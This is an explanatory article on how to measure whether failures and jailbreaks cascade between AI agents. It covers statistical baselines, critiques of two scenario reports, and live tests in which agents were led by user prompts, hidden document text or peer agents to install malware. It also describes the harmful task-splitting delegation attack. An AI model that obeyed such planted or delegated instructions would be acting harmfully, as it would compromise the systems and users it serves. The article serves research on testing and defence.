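# Testing whether failures cascade between AI agents: from written scenarios to measured effects

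## What a cascading failure is and what it must be compared with

A cascading failure is a failure in one part of a system that causes failures in other parts which would not otherwise have occurred. In an electricity grid, for example, one line can trip and shift its load to neighbouring lines, which then trip under the extra load. Researchers now also use the term for groups of AI agents, where one language model's output becomes another's input, so a single mistake could spread through the group and grow.

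Many published warnings about cascading failures rest on written scenarios, which describe how a failure could unfold but are written without running the system. A scenario can be plausible without showing whether live models (models that are run during the test, rather than imagined or scripted) would fail that way, or how often. Finding out requires a measurement, which is hard to interpret without knowing how often the same agents would have failed anyway.

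### Agents and topologies

An agent is a language model that acts over several steps with tools, memory or messages. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an agent from an ordinary prompt by a loop in which the system plans a step, acts on its environment, observes the outcome and repeats. Two or more agents whose outputs or actions affect one another make a multi-agent system.

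A company might use three agents to refund overcharged customers. A planner reads the refund policy and writes out the steps. An executor carries them out in the payment system. A checker approves or rejects the result by comparing it with the policy.

A system's topology is the pattern of which agents send messages to which others, and these three agents could be arranged in several ways. In a chain, the planner writes to the executor and the executor writes to the checker, so an error can only travel in that order. With an orchestrator and workers, a central agent divides the task, assigns the parts and combines the results. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025) points out that the workers generally cannot see the whole task. A bad division of the work therefore affects all of them. In a peer mesh, every agent can write to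 every other, and an error may return to the agent that made it and look like independent confirmation.

### Cascade, common cause or coincidence

Suppose the policy caps refunds at $50, but the executor pays refunds of $500 and the checker approves them. All three agents got it wrong. Several different sequences of events could have produced the same payment log.

The failure may have been a cascade, in which the planner misread the cap, the executor followed the plan, and the checker compared the payments with the plan instead of the policy. It may instead have been a common-cause failure, in which several agents fail because they share an input, a model or an environment, with nothing passed between them. For example, somebody may have mistyped the cap in the policy document, so that each agent read the wrong figure for itself. Or the agents may have made three unrelated errors that happened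 to occur in the same run. The planner could have misread the cap, the executor misplaced a decimal point, and the checker skipped the comparison.

Studies use "common-cause failure" and "cascade" in different ways, so readers need to check a study's definitions before its numbers. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, defines common-cause failures as multiple component failures from shared root causes, but *On the definition of common-cause failures*, a technical note in the journal *Nuclear Safety*, observes that no standard definition exists. "Cascade" has no settled definition either. *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (2026) applies "reliability cascade" to any of several faults that break a successful path through a sequence of decision, audit and escalation. These faults include incomplete execution, whether or not one agent's error caused another's.

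Testers can tell these histories apart by changing one input and rerunning the task. First, they give the executor a correct plan and leave everything else unchanged. (Removing the plan would not work, because the executor would fail without one.) If the executor and the checker now get the task right, their failures depended on the plan, and the original event was a cascade. If they still fail, the testers correct the policy document. If the document caused the agents' failures, they will now succeed. If neither change makes a difference, and the agents fail in the same run about as often as expected from their separate failure rates, there is no sign that their failures are connected. Each comparison needs many repetitions because model outputs vary from run to run.

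An experimenter can also insert a known error into one agent's input, or into the input that all the agents share, and compare the damage. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) did both across six multi-agent workflows in *From Local Errors to System Failures*. Errors in the shared input, which every agent received directly, cut mean accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. Errors at a single agent, which had to spread to affect the others, cut it by roughly 2 to 4 points. Testing only the shared input would therefore have measured mostly the direct effect of the errors on each agent rather than a cascade.

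Common causes deserve this much suspicion because language models share so much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models make correlated errors, and that the correlation is substantially higher between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. It is also higher between individually accurate models, so better models may not solve the problem. Using different models also does not correct faulty evidence that they all read. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) points out that neither voting nor debate removes the common failure that results.

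*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), a preprint by independent researchers, reports an experiment that varied whether two agents shared a model. Over 18,000 runs of a two-agent handoff, two copies of one model both failed in 90.0% of the runs in which either failed. Replacing one copy with a different model significantly reduced the association between the agents' failures, and choosing that model from another vendor brought no significant further reduction. This is good evidence that agents sharing a model are more likely to fail together. However, the 90.0% may reflect more than shared blind spots, because the message one agent hands to the other may also carry an error.

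### The independence baseline

The independence baseline is the rate at which the system would fail if the agents had no influence on one another's failures. It depends on how many agent failures it takes to make the whole system fail.

If each of the three refund agents fails independently in 10% of runs, and any one failure ruins the result, the system succeeds with probability 0.9³ = 0.729. It therefore fails in 27.1% of runs, 2.7 times the failure rate of one agent, without any cascade. For *n* agents that each fail with probability *p*, the system's failure rate is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With the same 10% failure rate per agent, a system of five agents fails in 41.0% of runs and a system of ten fails in 65.1%.

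So a higher failure rate with more agents is not evidence of a cascade. Failures would rise even if the agents' errors were independent, because each agent adds another chance of error. The comparison with one agent is also unfair, because that agent does only a third of the job. One agent that performed all three steps, with a 10% chance of error at each, would also fail 27.1% of the time. A study therefore also needs a single-agent baseline, in which one agent does the same whole tasks with comparable tools and budget.

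If the agents back one another up, so that the system fails only when all three do, the baseline falls to 0.1³, or 0.1%. Under majority voting, where two failures are enough, it is 2.8%. The baseline for the same agents, with the same individual reliability, can therefore range from 0.1% to 27.1% depending on the rule for combining their outputs. If a study reports how often a system failed but doesn't state that rule, readers can't calculate the baseline to compare it with.

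It is easy to misjudge how connecting the agents changes these numbers. The table shows three agents in a chain, each of which fails 10% of the time when its input is correct.

| How the failures arise | At least one agent fails | All three fail |
|---|---|---|
| Separately | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| Every error passes to all later agents | 27.1% | 10% |
| One shared cause behind every failure | 10% | 10% |

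A perfect cascade does not change the left-hand column. If any single failure already makes the system fail, the errors that follow do not affect the overall failure rate. They do raise the average number of agents that fail per run, from 0.30 to 0.56. In the right-hand column, the cascade multiplies the rate by a hundred, but so does the shared cause. A joint failure rate far above the baseline therefore shows that something connects the agents, but not what. Only an intervention of the kind described above can identify the connection.

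The 10% failure rate has to come from agents that work alone on correct input. Inside the cascading chain, the executor fails 19% of the time and the checker 27.1%, because they inherit errors. Someone who took those rates from the system's logs and combined them as if they were independent would get a false baseline of 46.9% and wrongly conclude that the chain did better than independent agents would.

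Even a modest shared cause of failure makes redundancy much less effective. Reliability engineers measure this with a beta factor, the fraction of a component's failures attributed to a cause it shares with the others. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to language models. With a beta factor of 0.1, a shared event makes all three of our agents fail in 1% of runs, and the remaining failures stay independent. The chance that all three fail is then about 1.1%, roughly eleven times the baseline of 0.1%.

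For language models, a beta factor of 0.1 may be too low. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) derives a beta factor of about 0.46 from an earlier finding that nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to roughly two independent votes. Under the engineering standard IEC 61508, the expected range for diverse electronics is 0.005 to 0.05. The 0.46 is inferred from another study's figure using a simple model, so it is best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate. In our example, it would put the rate at which all three fail near 4.6%.

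Tunctürk and colleagues also tested redundancy on live models. Three models separately read official web pages on chemical hazards, and a majority vote combined their answers. On the harder substances, the best model failed in none of 70 runs, the middle one in 7 of 69 and the weakest in 30 of 70, while the vote failed in 1 of 70. The vote failed far less often than the weakest model but did not clearly beat the best one. The evidence is thin, because the whole test covered only nine substances and all of the middle model's failures were on one of them. Still, it suggests that the measured benefit of adding agents depends on which single agent the group is compared with.

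### Three ways to state an effect

A study that measures the failure rate without the suspected cause (*p₀*) and with it (*p₁*) can compare the two in several ways, and the choice can make the same result look alarming or trivial.

- The risk difference is *p₁* − *p₀*.
- The risk ratio is *p₁* / *p₀*.
- The odds ratio is [*p₁* / (1 − *p₁*)] / [*p₀* / (1 − *p₀*)]. The odds of failure are the failures divided by the successes.

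Yu and colleagues found that one of their models, in a mesh, answered 38% of questions correctly in normal operation and 8% when every agent received an injected error. The failure rate therefore rose from 62% to 92%, which gives a risk difference of 30 percentage points, a risk ratio of 1.5 and an odds ratio of 7.0. The next table shows this pair of rates alongside two invented pairs.

| Failure rate without and with the cause | Risk difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
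|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% and 1% | 0.9 points | 10 | 10.1 |
| 10% and 27.1% | 17.1 points | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 62% and 92% | 30 points | 1.5 | 7.0 |

The top row is the worst result and the bottom row the mildest when they are ranked by risk ratio, but the order reverses when they are ranked by risk difference. The top row means nine additional failures in a thousand runs, which could be a catastrophe if each failure empties a bank account and a nuisance if each one misformats a report. Its ratio is also sensitive to chance, because a rate of 0.1% is only one failure in a thousand runs without the cause, and a second failure in those runs would cut the ratio from 10 to 5.

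When the baseline failure rate *p₀* is high, the risk ratio has little room to rise. No failure rate can exceed 100%, so the ratio can never exceed 1 / *p₀*. With a baseline of 62%, the ratio would be only 1.6 if every run failed, so the mesh's ratio of 1.5 is close to the worst possible outcome. The damage is clearer when we count successes instead of failures, because accuracy fell to about a fifth of its former level.

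The odds ratio has no such ceiling, and it gives the same strength of effect whether one counts failures or successes. But people misread it as a risk ratio. Here the odds ratio is 7.0, although failure became only one and a half times as likely. The two raw rates and their difference are the most useful figures for a reader who has to make a decision, and a ratio can supplement them.

Bhardwaj and colleagues show that several common measures of how strongly two agents' failures go together can only take values within limits set by the agents' individual failure rates. One such measure is the share of runs with any failure in which both agents failed. When failure rates differ between two conditions, these measures can therefore rank the conditions in the wrong order. They acknowledge that their own 90.0% figure is of this type.

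### What a scenario, a benchmark and a live test can establish

Risk managers separate what could happen from what can be measured about its impact and likelihood, a division that Reid and colleagues take from the ISO 31000 standard in their 2025 report. A written scenario addresses only what could happen. It can show that one agent's error could conceivably lead to a system failure, and a good scenario identifies the points where a check would interrupt that path. It cannot show how often such failures occur, because no agents were run.

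A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them, so researchers can use it to compare systems on equal terms. With a single-agent baseline, it can show that a multi-agent system does worse, but not why. Weak agents, a shared misreading or an error passed from one agent to another can all lead to a low score, and the final answer looks the same in each case. Average scores also hide the mix of inputs. Tunctürk and colleagues note that two systems with equal averages can behave very differently on inputs unlike those in the test.

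A test on live models can show that one agent's error causes other agents to fail, provided it has a comparison condition. Researchers run the real agents, usually in a simulated environment, with and without one specific change, and count the failures in each set of runs. If the only difference is an error at one agent, and other agents fail more often when it is present, the error caused the increase in that set-up. Without a comparison condition, a live run can prove that a failure is possible with real models, which a scenario cannot, but it cannot attribute the failure to the connection between agents.

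A cascade rate measured in an experiment may not apply to deployed systems. *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* states that its cascade rate summarises its own experimental sequences and does not estimate how often deployed systems fail. Simulations tend to be short, with few tools and tidy inputs, and even a small change to an agent's prompt can alter how a group behaves. Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying a simulated failure rate by a safety factor, which would be larger for complex environments and smaller for constrained, well-validated ones. The size of that factor is a judgement, and they offer no data for calculating it.

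## Two scenario analyses and the claims they leave untested

Two documents that warn of cascading failures among AI agents rest mainly on written scenarios. One is Failure-First's *Cross-Model Vulnerability Inheritance in Multi-Agent Systems*, a draft policy brief from a research practice that attacks AI models to find their weaknesses. The other is a 2025 report by Reid and colleagues for Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation. Both describe a plausible way for one agent's failure to spread to the next, but neither measures how often this happens with live models. Their claims are best read as testable hypotheses.

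### The Failure-First brief

The brief concerns attacks rather than mistakes. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its safety training should make it refuse. Failure-First uses "cross-model vulnerability inheritance" for the idea that a jailbreak of one agent can carry over to connected agents, even if they would refuse the same request from a user.

In the brief's delegation scenario, a user presents a harmful goal as a research task. A planning agent accepts the goal and breaks it into steps. An execution agent receives the steps as trusted instructions and carries them out, without the checks that a direct request from the user would have triggered. The proposed explanation is that safety checks between agents are typically weaker than those between a user and an agent.

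The brief draws on 172 multi-agent scenarios, 89 single-agent scenarios for comparison and 23 multi-turn sequences. One group of 34 scenarios deals with verification. In these, one agent writes something and leaves the safety check to a reviewer, the reviewer assumes the writer has already filtered it, and harmful content gets past both.

The writers decided how many scenarios of each kind to produce, so these counts don't show how common each kind of failure is. The appendix describes applying adversarial inputs to single-agent and multi-agent set-ups, and the brief mentions "preliminary testing". But it names no models, gives no number of runs and reports no attack success rate (the share of attack attempts that produce the prohibited outcome). Failure-First acknowledges that its patterns "require empirical validation at scale".

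The multi-turn sequences run for 5 to 10 turns, starting with harmless conversation and building up to openly harmful requests. Failure-First lists one key finding as that an agent which refuses in turn 1 may comply in turn 8, although it describes its spot checks as inconclusive. The evidence that this kind of escalation works on a single model is better. *The State of Adversarial AI Safety 2026* (Wedd, 2026), the same group's annual report, gives a success rate of 23.9% for 163 multi-turn attacks, against 0.7% for 1,210 older attacks that asked the model to play a character. That makes the multi-turn scenarios more believable but weakens the case that they reveal a multi-agent problem. A fair comparison would have to give the single agent the same number of turns.

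The brief concludes that this is "not a theoretical risk", which is surprising after so many caveats. Its reason is that connecting agents creates additional attack surfaces. This is true almost by definition, since every message between agents is another place to attempt an attack. But the brief does not test the separate claim that attacks succeed more often as a result.

Failure-First recommends mandatory multi-agent testing, within 12 months for high-risk uses and 18 months for all commercial systems. It also sells safety testing, so it has a commercial interest in the recommendation. Even if the danger isn't established, not knowing how serious a plausible risk is can be a good reason to test for it. The brief also proposes a numerical pass mark, which is harder to justify without data.

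### What the brief's validation checked

The brief's section on validation reports that every scenario passed schema validation, "safety linting" and cross-field checks. A schema specifies which fields a data file must contain and what type of value goes in each. A cross-field check compares the fields with one another and might confirm, for example, that every agent that sends a message is in the scenario's list of agents.

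These checks are useful because they catch missing entries and contradictions. They also let software load all the scenarios and run them in the same way. Anyone testing the brief's claims on live models would need files that pass these checks.

However, a well-formed file can describe something that never happens. If somebody rewrote the delegation scenario so that the execution agent noticed the harmful goal and refused, the new file would pass the same format checks. The checks therefore aren't evidence for either outcome, and they can't show that the attacks are realistic or that the 172 scenarios represent the attacks a deployed system would face.

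### What the group tested later

No later version of the brief appears to exist, but Failure-First has since published other work on multi-agent systems. In early 2026, it published eight posts over two weeks on Moltbook, a social network whose users are AI agents. The experiment tested, among other things, whether the framing of a safety argument changed how agents responded and whether new safety vocabulary would spread. Other agents adopted none of the five terms Failure-First introduced within 72 hours, and there were no significant differences between the experimental groups.

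The experiment tested live agents, and the group deserves credit for publishing four null results. But these results are weak evidence against spread because the posts attracted no organic engagement. If hardly any agents noticed the posts, the experiment could not show how agents respond to an idea they have received. Failure-First accepts that the effects may be absent at this scale or that the method may have been unsuited to detecting them.

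The group's measurements on Moltbook also relied on a keyword classifier that agreed with a language model's classification in only 26.7% of cases when the researchers re-coded a sample of 942 records. Failure-First's *Moltbook* lists cascading failures across agent boundaries among the implications for robots, but its analysis sorted 1,497 posts by attack pattern and did not follow a compromised output from one agent into another.

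Failure-First's *Multi-Agent Failure Scenarios* comes closer to reporting a rate. Attacks succeeded about 55% of the time across 50 scenarios involving a robot, and about 40% of the time in the five scenarios labelled "cascading failure", the lowest rate of six categories. Here "multi-agent" means that the robot takes instructions from a user, a bystander and a remote supervisor. "Cascading" mostly means that the robot becomes easier to manipulate after it complies with one questionable instruction, so these figures do not measure failures passing from one AI agent to another.

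The page also omits the models used and the number of runs. If each of the five scenarios ran once, 40% would be two successes out of five, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 77%. In the annual report, Wedd sets the sensible standard of making no claims from fewer than 20 samples.

That annual report covers 231 models and 135,305 pairs of attacks and responses, so the group can run large tests. It contains no success rate for a multi-agent system, yet Wedd recommends that regulators mandate testing of composed systems. Failure-First's *How AI systems fail* lists "emergent, not additive" multi-agent failures as a key insight. To support that claim, the group would need to show that connected agents fail more often than the independence baseline predicts. The Moltbook work and the robot scenarios are the only multi-agent studies on the page, and neither includes that comparison.

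### Gradient Institute's six failure modes

Reid and colleagues focus mainly on unreliable agents rather than attackers. They consider systems in which one organisation controls every agent and describe six ways such a system can fail even if each agent seemed safe when tested alone. They give an invented example of each failure.

| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failures | Other agents build on one agent's unexpected error | A misread sales chart inflates a factory's orders |
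| Inter-agent communication failures | A message is ambiguous or loses information | One agent calls a fragile substation "stable", and another announces that power is back |
| Monoculture collapse | Agents built on similar models share blind spots | Five fraud detectors all miss the same new scheme |
| Conformity bias | Agents endorse a peer's mistake and reinforce it | A strategy panel falls in behind one agent's preference for social media |
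| Deficient theory of mind | Agents misjudge what other agents know or will do | One agent stocks up on a product while another raises its price by 250% |
| Mixed motive dynamics | Agents pursue targets that conflict | An agent splits its orders into $9,999 pieces to avoid an approval rule |

Only some of these six failures are cascading failures. Monoculture collapse is a common-cause failure, because the fraud detectors would miss the scheme even if they never communicated. In the pricing and order-splitting examples, each agent does what its own target requires, and the combination causes the damage. The cascading failures are the reliability failures, conformity bias and some of the communication failures. A study that counted all six as "multi-agent failures" would overstate how often errors spread.

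Reid and colleagues begin their explanation of the reliability failures with the uneven abilities of language models. A model may handle an expert-level task and then fail at one that looks much simpler, so its errors are hard to anticipate. Reid and colleagues then claim that an agent that receives a flawed result from a peer "typically accepts the flawed input uncritically", whereas a human colleague might question it. The report's cascade depends on this claim, but the account of the mechanism cites no measurement of how often agents accept flawed input this way.

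The manufacturing example shows what would follow if the claim were true. A forecasting agent reads "10.5K units" on a bar chart as "105K units". A procurement agent calculates the materials for 105,000 units and places rush orders at a premium. A production-planning agent receives the inflated forecast and confirmation that the materials are on their way, then reorganises the factory and books overtime. A logistics agent reserves a fleet of trucks and warehouse space in three states. By the time the human managers notice, the company has committed millions.

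The confirmation of incoming materials looks to the planning agent like a second piece of evidence for high demand, but it exists only because of the original misreading. The scenario also shows where a check would help. The procurement agent could compare the order with past orders, and the logistics agent could compare the shipment with what the factory can produce.

The example leaves open how likely the sequence is. After the misreading, three agents in a row have to accept the figure. Suppose each does so with the same probability, whatever the others did. If that probability is 90%, about 73% of misreadings will reach the trucks. If it is 60%, only about 22% will. Both values fit the word "typically", but they would lead a company to very different decisions about how much checking to pay for. Estimating how often the whole sequence would occur also requires knowing how often the forecasting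 agent misreads a chart.

### Testing in stages

Reid and colleagues do not treat their examples as proof. They propose four stages of testing, each of which exposes the organisation to more potential harm than the one before:

1. Simplified simulations, which give early clues about how the agents interact.
2. Sandboxed tests, with realistic constraints but no connection to the outside world.
3. A limited pilot with extra safety controls and human oversight.
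4. Full deployment with monitoring for known failures and some way of discovering unknown ones.

If a later stage produces results that don't fit the earlier ones, the organisation should find out why before moving on. The pilot needs particular care because the extra human supervision may hide coordination problems that only appear once it is reduced. The team also warns against treating a lack of failures in simulation as evidence of safety. Rare failures may not appear in any reasonable number of ordinary runs, so testers should deliberately create difficult conditions.

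The report includes a test plan for the factory. Testers would first give the forecasting agent many kinds of charts and number formats, and record how often it misreads them. They would then insert the "105K" error into a sandboxed simulation and measure its total cost in materials, overtime and logistics contracts. Finally, they would time how long a human manager takes to trace the problem back to the forecast.

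This plan usefully separates the chance of an initial error from the damage that follows. It should also include repeated runs with the correct figure of 10,500, because procurement agents may over-order for other reasons. This addition would follow Reid and colleagues' own advice, elsewhere in the report, to repeat tests and compare results with baselines. They present the plan as an illustration and report no results from it.

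Their 2026 follow-up extends the analysis to agents from different organisations. Reid and colleagues describe its selection of failure modes as "weighted by current evidence", and they still list multi-agent evaluation among the gaps in method.

### Why write scenarios before there are data?

Scenarios are still useful, mainly because they help testers decide what to test. A system of four agents can go wrong in far more ways than a tester can try. The factory example specifies one error, one route it could take and two places where a check might stop it, which is most of an experimental design.

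Waiting for real failures is also risky if the failures are severe. In 2025, Reid and colleagues noted that there was little data on agents failing in the real world, partly because the technology was new and partly because organisations have reputational reasons to keep quiet. A company deciding whether to connect its agents to a payment system could not look up the failure rate, but it could still use a scenario to decide that large payments should need a second check, which is cheap compared with the loss it might prevent.

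According to Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, earlier written warnings anticipated the espionage campaign that the AI company Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A hacking group had used Anthropic's model Claude to break its work into harmless-looking subtasks, then had other Claude agents carry them out. This closely resembles Failure-First's delegation scenario and is good evidence that live models can be used in this way. It does not show how often the method works, or whether it works better than giving all the subtasks to one agent. A list of warnings that came true also can't show how often such warnings are right, because it omits the ones that did not come true.

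Written lists also miss some failures. Microsoft (2026) updated its taxonomy of agent failures after a year of red teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system. One addition covers attacks hidden in what an agent sees, such as text too small for a person to read, and Microsoft found "no meaningful precedent" for it in the first version. So if a set of scenarios leaves out a failure, that is poor evidence that the failure can't happen.

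### Turning the claims into hypotheses

A scenario becomes testable once it includes a comparison, a predicted direction and a result that would count against it. The table provides all three for one claim from each document. The thresholds are illustrative, and experimenters would have to settle on final values before seeing any results.

| | Failure-First | Reid and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | An execution agent applies weaker checks to a planner's instructions than to a user's | An agent typically accepts a peer's flawed input |
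| Comparison | The same harmful instructions, sent by the user or by the planner | The same procurement agent, with a forecast of 10,500 or 105,000 units |
| Prediction | Attacks succeed more often when the planner is the sender | The agent orders for about 105,000 units in over half of the runs with the wrong forecast, and rarely with the correct one |
| Refuting result | The 95% interval for the increase lies entirely below 5 percentage points | The 95% interval for the acceptance rate lies entirely below 50% |

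The delegation claim needs care because the planner both replaces the user as the sender and rewrites the harmful goal as a series of steps. If the attack succeeds, the execution agent may have trusted the planner or failed to recognise the goal in its new wording. Experimenters can separate these explanations by testing both wordings from both senders. If the rewritten steps succeed as often when they come straight from the user, trust between agents is not the problem, and stricter checks on their messages would not fix it.

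A fair test of the acceptance claim would give the procurement agent the order history that a human buyer would have, because an agent that sees only the forecast can't know that 105,000 is a strange number. If the agent then accepts the wrong figure in 30 of 100 independent runs, the 95% interval for its acceptance rate is about 22% to 40%, which refutes "typically" for this agent and this task. If it accepts the figure in 45 runs, the interval is about 36% to 55% and the question stays open. Testing the implied contrast with people would also require human buyers to do the same task.

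Writing predictions down in advance is useful because researchers' expectations in this field are often wrong. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* describes a study of whether the software around a model changes how safe the model appears in tests. The study began with five registered predictions about the direction of the effects, and the results contradicted three. Readers might have found all five convincing if they had appeared only in a written scenario.

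### The proposed limit of 1.5

Failure-First proposes that a multi-agent system should pass its safety test only if attacks succeed at no more than 1.5 times the single-agent rate. The brief doesn't explain where the number comes from. Its wording is also ambiguous, because "must not exceed single-agent baseline by more than 1.5x" could mean that up to 2.5 times the baseline is acceptable. The stricter reading seems intended.

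The brief reports no success rates, so this example uses invented ones for sets of the same size. If attacks succeeded in 9 of 89 single-agent scenarios (10.1%) and 26 of 172 multi-agent scenarios (15.1%), the risk ratio would be 1.49 and the system would pass. One more successful attack in the multi-agent set would raise the ratio to 1.55, and the system would fail.

A 95% confidence interval shows how little these results settle. The usual method works with the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error is

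√(1/26 − 1/172 + 1/9 − 1/89) ≈ 0.364.

Multiplying this by 1.96 gives 0.714, and *e* to the power 0.714 is about 2.04. Dividing and multiplying the ratio by 2.04 gives an interval from about 0.73 to 3.05. The results are therefore compatible with the multi-agent system being anywhere from about a quarter less vulnerable than the single agent to three times as vulnerable.

The brief does not specify how to handle this uncertainty. Given the same single-agent result of 9 in 89, three reasonable rules allow very different numbers of successful attacks.

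| Rule for passing | Most successes allowed out of 172 |
|---|---|
| The measured ratio is at most 1.5 | 26 |
| The whole interval lies below 1.5 | 11 |
| The interval does not lie wholly above 1.5 | 50 |

Under the second rule, a developer has to show that the system is safe enough, and the system passes only if attacks succeed less often on it than on the single agent. Under the third, the regulator has to show that the system is not safe enough, and a system can pass even if attacks succeed almost three times as often as on the single agent. The rules would differ less with larger samples.

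Larger samples would not fix the limit itself. A failure rate cannot exceed 100%, so no multi-agent system can breach a limit of 1.5 when the single-agent rate is above about 67%. Wedd reports that Qwen3-8b complied with 98.3% of 60 prompts from unfamiliar attack families, so a system built from that model would pass however badly its agents affected one another. At the other extreme, Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted all 62 standard attacks. With a baseline of zero, the highest rate allowed is also zero, so a single successful attack on a system of such agents would exceed the limit.

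A system can also exceed the limit without any cascade. Suppose an attacker can separately reach two agents that never exchange messages, each gives in with probability *p*, and harm from either one counts. The independence baseline is then 2*p* − *p*². Dividing it by *p* gives a ratio of 2 − *p*, which is above 1.5 whenever *p* is below 50%. If *p* is 10%, the system's rate is 19% and the ratio is 1.9. The extra exposure is a security problem, but isolating the agents from one another would not reduce it.

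A serious cascade can stay within the limit. If messages between agents raise the attack success rate from 50% to 70%, the ratio is only 1.4, but 20 more of every 100 attacks succeed.

It also isn't obvious which single agent should supply the baseline when a system mixes models. Wedd found average attack success rates, including partial successes, of 11.0% for Anthropic's models and 61.1% for those of Liquid, another developer. If two agents in one system had these rates, the limit would be 16.5% with the Anthropic agent as the baseline and about 92% with the Liquid agent.

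Inaccurate grading can make a system look safer, relative to a single agent, than it is. If attacks truly succeed 10% of the time on a single agent and 20% of the time on the system, but an automated grader also marks a fifth of the failed attacks as successes, the measured rates become 28% and 36%. The measured ratio is then about 1.3, when the true ratio is 2. This risk is realistic, since a language model confirmed only 20.1% of the successes that Wedd's keyword-based grader had identified.

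A regulator who wanted to limit cascades specifically would do better to measure how far the attack success rate falls when testers replace the compromised agent's message with a clean one. A separate cap on the system's overall attack success rate could cover systems that are easy to attack for other reasons.

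## Attacks passed from one agent to another: what live tests measured

Failure-First's delegation scenario predicts that an agent will accept a harmful instruction more readily from another agent than from a user. Several research teams have attacked live models by more than one route, and their results do not support that prediction as a general rule. A peer agent was the most effective sender in some set-ups but much less effective than a trusted source in others. The authority that the system gives the sender seems to matter more than whether the sender is an AI.

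### Eighteen models attacked by three routes

*The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison. It tested whether agents running on isolated virtual machines could be made to install malware on those machines. The agents used 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The instruction arrived in the user's prompt, in hidden text inside a document the agent retrieved, or in a request from another agent. Each model faced six versions of the attack by each route, and an attempt counted as a success only if the agent installed the malware and it ran.

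The published figures changed a great deal between versions of the paper. An earlier version covered 17 models and gave one yes-or-no result for each model on each route. The last column of the table totals the individual results from the later version's appendix. For example, the six variants of the attack worked on 17, 15, 17, 18, 10 and 12 of the 18 models through the peer route.

| Route | Models compromised, earlier version | Models compromised at least once, later version | Successful attempts, later version |
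|---|---|---|---|
| User's prompt | 7 of 17 (41%) | 17 of 18 (94%) | 80 of 108 (74%) |
| Retrieved document | 9 of 17 (53%) | 15 of 18 (83%) | 63 of 108 (58%) |
| Peer agent | 14 of 17 (82%) | 18 of 18 (100%) | 89 of 108 (82%) |

The rise is more likely due to scoring than to new models, which can't explain much of it because sixteen models appear in both versions. The later version counts a model as compromised if any of the six attempts worked. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all three routes in the earlier version and was compromised through all three in the later one.

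### Compromised once is not a success rate

The paper's headline figure of 100% for peer agents is the share of models that were compromised at least once, not the share of attacks that succeeded. If attempts are independent, a model compromised by only 10% of them has a 47% chance of being compromised at least once in six attempts, and a model compromised by half of them has a 98% chance. With enough attempts, almost any model that is not perfectly secure will count as compromised.

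Claude Sonnet 4 installed the malware in one of six attempts through the user's prompt and in four of six through a peer, but it counts as compromised by both routes. Comparisons between models have the same problem, because two models can both count as compromised even if one follows malicious instructions far more often. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), which tests agents with attacks planted in their working environment, found that Claude Opus 4.6 followed the planted instruction in 9.5% of 200 tasks and GPT-5.2 in 66.2%, about seven times as often.

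An attacker who can retry without being noticed mainly needs one success, so it matters whether any attempt works. A company needs the success rate to estimate how many attacks will get through, as does anyone comparing the danger of different routes.

### Why the same models make a paired comparison

Lupinacci and colleagues tested every model by every route, so each model can be compared with itself. A model that falls to both the user and the peer gives no information about which is more dangerous, and neither does one that resists both. Only the models that fall to one and not the other do. These are the results of the earlier version:

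| | Fell to the peer | Resisted the peer |
|---|---|---|
| Fell to the user | 6 | 1 |
| Resisted the user | 8 | 2 |

Nine models fell to only one of the two routes, and for eight of them it was the peer route. If the routes were equally dangerous, each of these models would be as likely to fall to one as to the other, and a split at least as uneven as 8 to 1 would occur about 3.9% of the time (McNemar's exact test). The earlier version therefore offers moderate evidence that the peer route was more effective, although a summary table in it contradicts the detailed results for one model.

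The later version offers almost no evidence on this measure. Llama 4 is the only model that resisted the user and gave in to the peer, and no model did the reverse. The difference between 94% and 100% therefore rests on a single model, which could just as easily have gone the other way by chance.

The peer succeeded more often than the user on seven of the 18 models (Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Llama 4 and Qwen3 30B), less often on five and equally often on six. Chance alone would easily produce a split of 7 to 5. The six attacks on each model tend to succeed or fail together, so the 108 attempts per route should not be treated as independent observations.

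The average hides a difference between models. Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 resisted users best, together giving in to 3 of 18 attempts, but they gave in to 13 of 18 from a peer. For the other fifteen models, the peer made no overall difference (77 of 90 attempts succeeded through the user and 76 of 90 through the peer). The models with the strongest defences against users may be the ones whose defences fail to carry over to peers. However, this pattern was found after the fact, and choosing the models with the lowest scores on one route exaggerates the contrast, since some of those scores will be low by luck. The pattern would be a good hypothesis for a new test.

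### What else changed with the sender

Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models apply different security policies to different senders, but their experiment can't quite establish this because more than the sender changed. The user's prompt and the document surrounded the command with pressuring language that might have aroused suspicion, while the peer could pass on the command alone. The agent in the peer condition also had a different system prompt, which stated that other agents would invoke it "to complete specific operations", so obeying a peer was its normal job.

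The order of the routes also depends partly on what the receiving agent can do with its tool. In a smaller test on three models, the researchers replaced the general-purpose terminal with a tool with one narrow function. Attacks from users and documents still worked on every model, but none worked through a peer, because the receiving agent extracted only the part of the message that the tool needed. When the researchers used a different restricted tool that offered more options, attacks through a peer worked on all three models again.

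### Keeping the text the same

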